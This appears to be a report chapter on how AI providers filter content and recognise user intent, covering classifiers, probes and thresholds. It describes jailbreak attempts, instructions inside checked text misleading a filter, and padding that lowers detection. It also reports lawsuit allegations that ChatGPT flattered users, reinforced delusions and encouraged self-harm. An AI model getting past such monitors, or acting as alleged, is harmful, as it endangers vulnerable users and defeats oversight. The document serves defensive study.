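Anthropic has relied on such classifiers even more heavily in 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

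Those safeguards affect many more people than the weapons classifiers did. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, when the first version of Fable launched in June, under 5% of sessions triggered them on average. This is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, which is a share of queries. Much of the difference probably comes from the subject, since security engineers and intruders ask for many of the same things.

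Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but acknowledges that the classifiers still block some benign work. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while Anthropic works on the false positives. After nearly two years of development, there is still a trade-off between missing attacks and blocking customers.

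### Language models that read the policy

Some filters are models that take the provider's written policy as input, along with the content, and check whether the content breaks the rules. The provider can then change the policy by editing the document, without retraining the model.

The best-known example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download. It writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms, subjects too subtle for a small classifier, developers with too few examples to train one, and uses where a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, written as prompts for the model.

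OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compared the two models with others on three tests. In the first, each model received several policies at once and had to give the right label under every one. The other two tests used F1 scores.

| Model | Right under every policy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
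| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The special training helped, since the larger version beat the model it came from on all three tests. Size helped much less, as the smaller version tied with the larger one on the moderation set and did slightly better on ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot. Most providers would therefore gain little from paying for the larger version.

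OpenAI names two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than the model does when working from the policy alone. The model is also slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI deals with this in its own products by using smaller classifiers to select what the Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes by running it in the background so that users do not have to wait.

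OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. Reviewers who rely on this reasoning should check it against the policy's text.

Instructions inside the content being checked may also mislead a language-model filter. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make each model ignore the developer's instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted in 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary model of the same size. The test used the models as chatbots, which is not their purpose, so it does not show how often an attacker could make the filter give a wrong label. Providers should test this before relying on a filter, because it will constantly read text written by strangers.

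Models have more trouble applying long policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules of a supplied policy each conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. A harder set added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest replaced familiar safety concepts with fictional ones, so that models had to rely on the policy text alone.

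The larger gpt-oss-safeguard found exactly the right set of broken rules in 38.6% of cases with the easiest policies, 2.0% with policies that had exceptions and 0.2% with policies that had fictional concepts. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. Both models would score higher on simple blocking, because the average conversation broke about six rules, and a filter that found five of them would fail this test but still block the answer. Exact results matter more when a provider has to tell a user or a regulator which rule applied.

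Accuracy rose when the researchers asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard then found the exact set in 42.3% of cases with exceptions, up from 2.0%. This method requires a separate check for every rule, and those policies averaged nearly 29 rules. A provider can get some of the same benefit with fewer checks by splitting a long policy into short ones and writing each exception next to the rule it changes.

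Some of the mistakes resemble those of a keyword list. Models reacted to a phrase regardless of who had used it or whether the speaker was rejecting it, so they could flag a chatbot for a statement it had only quoted.

### Faster policy-reading models

Live chat services used to need classifiers with fixed categories, because a model that writes its reasoning can take seconds for each check. Several models released in 2026 are designed to be faster while keeping the flexibility of gpt-oss-safeguard. These models, which Ponak and colleagues call "decision models", score a fixed set of possible answers instead of writing a response.

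Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, shows how this works. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn every check into a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer promotes violence. The model produces one raw score for "yes" and another for "no", and a formula converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

s = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

If the two scores are equal, s is 0.5. If the score for "yes" is 2 higher, s is about 0.88. A single step of computation gives the provider a score that it can compare with a threshold.

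Teaching a small model to follow unfamiliar rules was harder than teaching it to recognise harm in general. The researchers paired the same text with different questions, so the model could not succeed by answering "yes" to anything that looked dangerous. For example, the right answer for a threat to burn down a house was "yes" when the question was about violence and "no" when it was about a neighbouring category.

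Trained on public data alone, the model had an F1 score of 61.1% on policies it had not seen, with 46% recall. Adding generated pairs of this kind raised F1 to 84.4% and recall to 95%. The finished model, which merges several trained versions, scored 91.3% on a separate test of new policies, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1%. Both models scored 84.9% on general text safety. Mistral designed the policy test itself, but the result is believable because its own model scored lower. Written reasoning still seems to help with unfamiliar rules, though perhaps not enough to justify the delay in a live chat.

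Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that it runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a small company can afford. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, it also accepts images.

Other developers have taken similar approaches. PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, has 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories in one pass. The labelling model CoPE now has a version that answers many policy questions at once. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) says the cost of running this version stays roughly constant as the number of questions grows, apart from the cost of a longer prompt. If that holds in practice, it would remove much of the expense of checking rules separately.

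*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning for some policies and skips it for others. Its overall F1 was 90.3%, only 0.2 points below gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. *LPG* (2026) proposes keeping the reasoning in a short series of internal states instead of writing it out.

A provider considering any of these models should check that changing the policy changes the model's verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this for images by keeping the picture the same, changing the rule so that the right answer changes, and checking whether the model's answer changes too. The same test works for text and would expose a filter that keeps to its original categories, as Llama Guard often did with Bluesky's policy.

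A new service is usually best served by starting with a policy-reading model, because its rules will change often and it will have few labelled examples. Once the rules are stable and reviewers have checked enough of the model's decisions, the provider can use the reviewers' labels to train a dedicated classifier for the categories with the most traffic.

### Probes

While a language model writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe uses those numbers directly. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

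zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

In these formulas, aₜ stands for the activations at token t, w for the weights and b for the constant. The sigmoid function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 4 becomes about 0.98.

The generating model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

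This simple version works badly on a streaming answer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the probe produces 1,000 scores, and one freak score above the threshold would cut off a harmless reply. The researchers therefore trained their probe on the average of the latest 16 scores:

mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The high score alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −3.25, which gives about 4%, so the stream continues. In a harmful passage, many neighbouring tokens score high and the average rises, though a few of those tokens may reach the user first. When the probe is running, the system replaces the plain average with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then needs to store only one number.

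Labels create a different problem because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a streaming probe has to judge unfinished answers. If two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would treat that paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe would learn to score it at about 50%, although the paragraph is harmless in both answers.

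Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving each position in the answer a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

qₜ = e^(mₜ) / Σₛ e^(mₛ)

Loss = Σₜ qₜ · CE(y, σ(mₜ))

The sum in the first formula runs over all positions s in the answer, so the weights add up to 1. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The full method also divides the scores by a "temperature" that controls how sharply the weights differ, but the researchers set it to 1.

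With these weights, a position that averages 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that averages −4. Training on a harmful exchange therefore concentrates on the passage that looks harmful rather than the innocent opening. If a position in a harmless exchange mistakenly scores high, it gets most of the weight and a large penalty. This matters for a streaming filter because a single false alarm ends the answer.

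The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most. A probe that read every layer of the model let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

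However, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A probe that blocked answers by itself would therefore annoy the users of a service for researchers.

Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone, because the two agreed less closely with each other than two separate classifiers did. The researchers chose the best mix on the same data they used to report its result, which tends to overstate performance, but an equal mix did almost as well. Anthropic's production design gives the probe 55% of the final score and the classifier 45%. The classifier runs only when the probe detects something suspicious, which reduces computation.

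A probe cannot replace the other methods of building a filter, because its training examples still need labels. In this case, a classifier built from the larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored the examples, and the probe may have learned that classifier's mistakes. Companies that build on another firm's model through an API usually cannot access its activations, so they must rely on that firm's probes or on text filters.

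### How much a second layer adds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually clear figures on how two checks work together in its image generator. Classifiers examine the request before the generator starts. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to apply content policies to text and pictures, then checks the material going into the generator and the finished image before the user sees it.

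OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and ran the generator on them. A grading model judged each result ten times, and the company used the consensus to decide which images broke its rules. It then worked out which of those images each check would have stopped. It ran this test for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws.

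| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Either check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, the image check was the stronger of the two, but without the prompt check, 87 forbidden images would have reached users instead of 27. A prompt check also saves the cost of generating images that nobody will see.

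The two checks made largely unrelated mistakes. If their errors had been independent, together they would have caught about 97.1% of the forbidden images in standard mode and 88.0% in thinking mode, very close to the actual results. OpenAI's text monitor for GPT-5.6 did much worse by this measure, especially in cybersecurity, probably because a request and a picture are very different kinds of evidence, while a written question and its answer often hide the same thing in the same way.

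About 0.8% of all images generated in thinking mode were forbidden and got through, compared with 0.9% in standard mode. The two checks together missed a larger share of the forbidden images in thinking mode (12.5%), but the model produced far fewer of them because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. The easy cases had probably disappeared before reaching the filters, which left a smaller and harder set. A provider whose filter's recall falls after a model update should therefore check how much harmful material the model now produces before concluding that the filter has become worse.

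These prompts were deliberately hostile, so the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary users receive a forbidden image. The count also depends on the grading model, so the table would omit any forbidden image that model wrongly passed. For biological risks, OpenAI tested the image monitor on a separate set of 772 images, but reports only that the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of its text systems. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for the two checks in the table.

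## Recognising a user's intent across a conversation and an account

A nurse might ask a chatbot what dose of a heart drug would kill an adult in order to avoid a mistake on the ward. A poisoner or someone thinking about suicide could send the same question. The filters described so far can detect that the question is about a lethal dose, but working out which of these people sent it requires evidence from outside the question.

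### Three meanings of "intent"

A provider can use "intent" to mean what a request asks for, what the user plans to do with the answer, or whether the user is at risk. Judgements on these three often differ. A fraudster may ask for a polite letter from a bank, which is a harmless request with a harmful purpose. A user in crisis may ask for help finding a new home for a pet. The request and its purpose are harmless, but the user may be in danger.

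Official documents cover different meanings of intent recognition. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires providers to improve how well answers respond to the intent of users' input, which concerns what the request asks for. The Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) does not name intent recognition, but it calls on developers to filter input so that people with malicious purposes do not obtain harmful content. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services cover users at risk. A provider that advertises intent recognition should therefore specify which meaning applies to its system.

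Each kind of evidence helps with some of these questions more than others.

| Evidence | What the request asks for | What the user means to do | Whether the user is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Usually clear, unless the user disguises it | Weak, since a stated purpose may be untrue | Strong if the user mentions suicide openly |
| Earlier turns | Explain references such as "the second one" | May reveal a target, a grievance or an ordinary job | May show distress building up |
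| Uploaded files | Often contain the task itself, such as code to change | May show a real project or a stranger's private data | Sometimes, as with a farewell letter |
| Account history | Of little use | Repeated attempts after refusals, or a verified profession | Earlier mentions of self-harm |
| Age signals | Of little use | Of little use | Affect which content is suitable and whom the provider can alert |

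Most of these signs also have an innocent explanation. Somebody who rewords a question five times after a refusal may be trying to get past the filter, or may be a chemist who needs the answer urgently for work. An account's history can also combine the activity of several people, for example when a family shares a tablet.

### Following a conversation

The most direct way to use earlier turns is to run a classifier over the whole conversation each time a message arrives. This preserves the context, but the amount of text to process grows quickly. In a conversation of 50 equally long messages, the classifier would process 1,275 messages' worth of text instead of 50, unless the system stores and reuses its earlier computation. A few alarming lines also become a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows. The model's own safeguards can also weaken. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks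 may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safety features worked more reliably in short conversations than in long ones.

A cheaper method is to keep a running risk score. The filter scores only the new message, shrinks the old total a little and adds the two together:

Rₜ = 0.8 × Rₜ₋₁ + sₜ

Here Rₜ is the total after message t, and sₜ is the score of that message alone. Suppose ordinary messages score 0.1 and alarming ones score 1. If the total never shrank, 50 ordinary messages would add up to 5, more than three alarming messages would. With the shrinking, an ordinary conversation settles at 0.5, and three alarming messages in a row raise it to 2.7. But if ten ordinary messages separate each alarming message from the next, the total never rises much above 1.5. A threshold of 2 would then miss a patient attacker or a user whose distress comes and goes.

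A reasoning model can describe what is happening instead of producing a number. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that suggested a serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note and how long to take it into account. When announced in May 2026, the system covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI was considering extending it to biology and cybersecurity.

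OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the evidence was spread over several conversations, the improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52% respectively. The company gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The results show that earlier context helps, but not how many dangerous cases the system still misses.

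Mistakes in the notes matter more than mistakes in a single score, because a wrong note can affect how ChatGPT treats an innocent user in later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes in everyday conversations. This finding is reassuring about ordinary use, but it does not measure how often a note led ChatGPT to treat a user as suspect without good reason.

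A provider can reduce this danger by having the reasoning model list more than one plausible purpose, with the messages that support each. For the question about the heart drug, the list might include patient safety, a crime novel, suicidal thoughts and a planned poisoning. If the only evidence for poisoning were one angry remark about a relative, a reviewer could see from the list how weak that evidence was, whereas a single confident explanation would hide it.

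Account-level detection covers a longer period, so it can catch someone who spreads a plan over many conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among the tools that analyse users' content and behaviour. When these tools flag an account or a conversation, trained staff examine the surrounding messages and the pattern of behaviour over time. If they decide to ban the user, the company may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop new ones.

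### Reading intent from a model's activations

Probes may detect a harmful request that careful wording hides from a text filter. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) studies how the signal of harmfulness develops as a prompt passes through a model's layers.

For each layer, they calculated a "harm direction", the direction in which the activations of harmful and harmless training prompts differ most clearly, after allowing for variation within each group. They then measured how closely a new prompt's activations point in that direction:

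pₗ = (hₗ · vₗ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖vₗ‖)

Here hₗ is the activations of the prompt's last token at layer l, and vₗ is the harm direction at that layer. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors keeps pₗ between −1 and 1. In Llama 3.1, pₗ typically started near zero for harmful prompts and rose steadily to about 0.4 or more in the last layers. For harmless prompts, it stayed flat or wavered around zero.

The researchers' detector, HERALD, condenses the values from all the layers into seven numbers, including the final value, the total rise, the share of layers where the value increased and the first layer where it passed a set level. A neural network with 288 parameters then classifies the prompt. Storing the harm directions for a model with 32 layers takes 262 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a separate guard model with 7 billion parameters.

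HERALD was tested inside four language models and compared with four guard models, labelled A to D in the paper. The table gives F1 scores on a jailbreak test, two tests of more ordinary harmful content, and all eight tests together.

| Detector | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OpenAI's moderation set | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD in OLMo2 | 98.4 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 89.3 |
| HERALD in Llama 3.1 | 95.8 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 86.3 |
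| HERALD in Mistral | 94.3 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 86.3 |
| HERALD in Qwen3 | 92.1 | 62.7 | 70.3 | 84.7 |
| Guard A | 66.1 | 52.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| Guard B | 58.3 | 66.4 | 75.9 | 71.4 |
| Guard C | 96.9 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 84.4 |
| Guard D | 96.4 | 78.9 | 81.5 | 87.8 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD beats every guard on jailbreaks whichever model it runs in. Their figures support this only for OLMo2, where HERALD scored 98.4 against 96.9 for the best guard. In the other three models, it scored below both Guard C and Guard D. Guard D also outscored every version of HERALD on ToxicChat and on OpenAI's moderation set. The researchers do not name the guards, so a provider cannot check whether they are the ones it would otherwise use.

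The OLMo2 version scored 98.4 on jailbreaks when it followed the signal through the layers and 96.3 when it used only the final layer's value. Most of the useful information was therefore already in the last layer, but a service with many jailbreak attempts can gain the extra accuracy with almost no overhead.

The researchers tested the method on single prompts, so it is less clear that it would work on conversations. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered the Llama version's F1 from 86.3 to 81.5, so a few friendly messages might have a similar effect. A variant that used the highest value from any layer fell less, to 83.8.

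The paper's subtitle refers to "adversarial intent", but the training labels record whether a prompt is harmful, not what its author intended. If the nurse and the poisoner type the same words into new conversations, the model computes the same activations for both. Probes can reveal the content a disguised request seeks, but they cannot detect a user's purpose if the text contains no evidence of it.

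### When the deciding fact is missing

Industrial machines provide a clearer test of this limit because the facts that determine whether a command is safe are known. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) examined systems that let operators control machines by typing ordinary sentences. The same instruction to run a machine at 100 revolutions per minute may be safe when the protective light beam in front of it is clear and dangerous when something interrupts the beam.

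The researchers gave Llama Guard 3 typed commands without the machine's rules or current state. It failed to flag 31 of 35 out-of-range commands and all 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. The researchers call these figures response frequencies, not error rates, because the filter could not know the permitted range. Another filter, Granite Guardian 3, missed only 8 of the out-of-range commands and 16 of the state-dependent ones, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands, compared with 2 for Llama Guard. Granite had not been given the machine's state either, so its extra flags reflect a greater tendency to flag commands, not better information about them.

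Supplying the rules solved much of the problem with out-of-range commands. Given only the commands, the general-purpose model Mistral 7B denied 8 of the 35 that were out of range. Given the rules as well, it denied 32, but it also denied 4 harmless commands that it had previously allowed.

Rules were not enough when a command's safety depended on the machine's state. Taukoor and colleagues therefore built 15 pairs, each with one command in two situations, one safe and one unsafe. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both situations correctly. Without information about the state, no model could reliably tell them apart. Because most of all the test cases were unsafe, a model that denied everything was right in 66% of them, while one that allowed everything was right in 34%. Neither model got any pair right.

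With the state included, the four models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. The state made correct answers possible, but some models still failed to use it.

Providers can apply the paired test to intent recognition. They could ask the question about the heart drug once after a conversation about checking prescriptions, and once after a conversation in which the user describes wanting revenge on a relative. A system should get credit only if it helps in the first conversation and withholds the dangerous detail in the second, so a system that always refuses would score zero.

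The comparison is limited because a sensor can detect whether a light beam is clear, but nothing can measure a person's purpose, and users can lie about it. Taukoor and colleagues included ten commands with unsupported claims that somebody had approved them. Llama Guard flagged one and Granite flagged seven, but recognising such a claim does not show whether it is true. The same applies when a user claims to be a nurse, unless the provider has verified it.

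Even good evidence leaves most suspects innocent when the harmful purpose is rare. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask about lethal doses plans to poison someone. Suppose also that a certain pattern of earlier messages appears in 80% of poisoners' conversations and in 0.1% of everybody else's. The pattern is then 800 times as common among poisoners, but among 100,000 people it would point to about 100 innocent users and, with luck, the one poisoner:

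0.8 / (0.8 + 100) ≈ 0.8%

More than 99% of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. Being flagged is still a good enough reason to leave a dangerous detail out of an answer, because most users lose little without it, but it is a poor reason to accuse anyone.

### Acting on signs of self-harm

Evidence that a user is at risk calls for help as well as caution, and some providers in China now have a legal duty to help. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions.

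These providers must collect the user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact.

The rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless the service offers continuing emotional interaction. A general-purpose chatbot may be hard to classify, since many people confide in products sold as work assistants. A provider that breaks the rules and so endangers someone's life or health, with harmful consequences, faces a fine of up to 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. That is a small sum for a large company, but in serious cases the authorities can also order the provider to stop the service.

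Latham & Watkins describe the duty as beginning when the provider detects a life-threatening situation, which leaves open how certain the provider has to be. A provider that sends alerts too readily could expose a private crisis to the wrong person, such as an abusive partner listed as the emergency contact, but a late alert may be useless. A provider should probably have a trained person confirm the risk when time allows, and let users change their emergency contact easily.

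ChatGPT relies more on encouraging users to seek help themselves. According to OpenAI, it shows local crisis resources, encourages users to contact a professional or someone they trust, and directs them to emergency services in the most serious cases. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the company's systems and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. The alert contains only what the parents need to keep the teenager safe, and they cannot read the conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact to receive such alerts.

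The main difference from the Chinese rules is consent. An adult ChatGPT user can choose whether anyone is alerted, whereas a Chinese companion service must ask for a contact and notify that person when life is in danger. The voluntary system protects privacy better, but it may miss isolated people, who are less likely to name a contact.

A lawsuit from June 2026 concerns what a provider should do with warning signs it already holds. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that a woman told ChatGPT over several months that she wanted to die and had attempted suicide. It also alleges that OpenAI stored and profiled these messages but never alerted her family or a crisis service, and that the chatbot encouraged her to kill herself. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, OpenAI had the evidence and failed to recognise it or act on it.

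### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but used the same counsel, and that the complaints share large identical passages. The eight lawsuits are therefore weak evidence that the states reached the same conclusions independently.

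The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the alleged results were reinforced delusions, dangerous medical advice and, in some cases, encouragement to harm oneself or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that ChatGPT allegedly helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Arizona also accuses the chatbot of encouraging teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraging them from telling their parents.

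If ChatGPT did behave this way, the model's replies were part of the danger that intent recognition should detect. A system that monitors only the user's messages would not detect a chatbot agreeing with a delusion or talking a teenager out of asking for help. Providers should therefore check both whether the user shows distress and how the model responds to it.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures describe typical use and are little help in understanding the minority in serious trouble, whom the lawsuits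 are about.

The states want courts to order stronger protections and impose penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values. That demand goes well beyond how a chatbot should treat a distressed user.

Much of the states' legal argument is that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks. Other governments have made similar complaints. Florida sued in June, and Texas has also sued, alleging harmful advice and a product that is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California followed in November with a lawsuit over allegedly deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. Whatever the courts decide, a provider that advertises its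 ability to recognise distress would be wise to publish how often it fails to do so.

### Privacy, false accusations and the police

Intent recognition becomes more accurate but also more intrusive when a provider keeps more of what its users write. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and violent fantasies they would never act on. OpenAI restricts its reviewers' access to user information, requires them to work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. Its safety summaries are short and expire, so they are less intrusive than a permanent record. But if something a person writes at their worst moment is flagged, a stranger may still read the conversation.

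OpenAI treats threats to others differently from self-harm. CADE Project reports that in 2025 the company did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. For threats to others, OpenAI says that automated tools flag a case, and trained reviewers either dismiss it or pass it on for a deeper investigation against structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

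OpenAI does not require a user to name a target, a method and a time before it contacts the police. Requiring all three would miss people who keep part of their plan to themselves. Dropping the requirement leaves more to reviewers' judgement, which makes it easier for them to mistake a novelist or an angry employee for an attacker.

A mistaken referral to the police is also harder to undo than a mistaken ban. Users can appeal against a ban, and a successful appeal restores most of what they lost. OpenAI describes no similar appeal against a referral, and an appeal could hardly undo a search or an arrest.

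Failing to intervene can have serious consequences too. In a British Columbia case from February 2026, OpenAI employees debated for months whether to intervene after internal systems flagged a person's conversations, and the company's leadership decided against it. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit after ChatGPT allegedly discouraged hotline contact* attributes this account to *The Wall Street Journal*. Victims' families sued in April, and the province sued in September. The account suggests that detection worked but the company struggled to decide whether to act.

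Sometimes the person in danger is someone other than the user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a stalker's delusion. OpenAI responded that it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts and was reviewing the complaint. Suspending an account stops further conversations with ChatGPT, but it does not warn the person being stalked.

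If a user may be suicidal, alerting a contact they have chosen is usually less harmful than sending the police. That option rarely exists when the threat is to somebody else, so police referral is hard to avoid in the most serious cases. A provider should refer a user to the police only after a person has read the conversation, considered innocent explanations and recorded why they do not fit.

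## Setting thresholds and choosing the response to a flag

A filter's scores have no effect until the provider decides which scores count as flags and how to respond to a flag. These two decisions depend on each other. A threshold that flags ten innocent users for every guilty one may be acceptable if a flag only removes a detail from an answer, but not if it closes an account.

### Ten million exchanges a day

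If a chatbot service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful exchanges and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 900 of the harmful exchanges and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

The table compares this filter with two possible improvements.

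| Filter | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| False positive rate of 0.1%, then a second check | 855 | 500 | 63% |

The second row is optimistic because it assumes recall stays at 90%. Raising the threshold of the same filter would normally make it miss more harmful exchanges. If recall fell to 60%, the filter would flag 600 harmful exchanges and precision would be 38%. The provider needs a better classifier to get the result in the table.

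The third row shows a cascade, in which a first check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more. Here the second check keeps 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. It examines about 10,900 exchanges a day, or 0.1% of the traffic, so the provider can use a slow model that needs a lot of compute. But the service misses another 45 harmful exchanges a day, and overall recall falls to 85.5%.

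That result requires a second check that can detect the first one's mistakes. If the same alarming words triggered both checks, and the second kept 30% of the false flags, precision would be only 22%. The provider should test the second check on exchanges that the first has already flagged. Its error rate on ordinary traffic would be misleadingly low, because that traffic includes easy harmless cases, most of which the first check would have filtered out.

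### Thresholds and the severity of harm

Every threshold "encodes a policy tradeoff", as the software company Transloadit puts it in a guide to AI moderation. A simple calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful exchange and F the cost of acting against a harmless one. Acting is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

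which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a provider considers a missed insult twice as bad as a wrongly blocked message, it should block when the probability of an insult is above one third. If it considers missed instructions for a nerve agent 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, it should block when the probability of such instructions is above about 0.1%.

Nobody can measure these costs precisely, and for severe harms a guess can have drastic results. At a cost ratio of 10,000 to 1, the provider in the example would block every exchange even slightly riskier than average. It is therefore sensible to also set a maximum false positive rate for each category, and to look for a better classifier if recall at that rate is too low.

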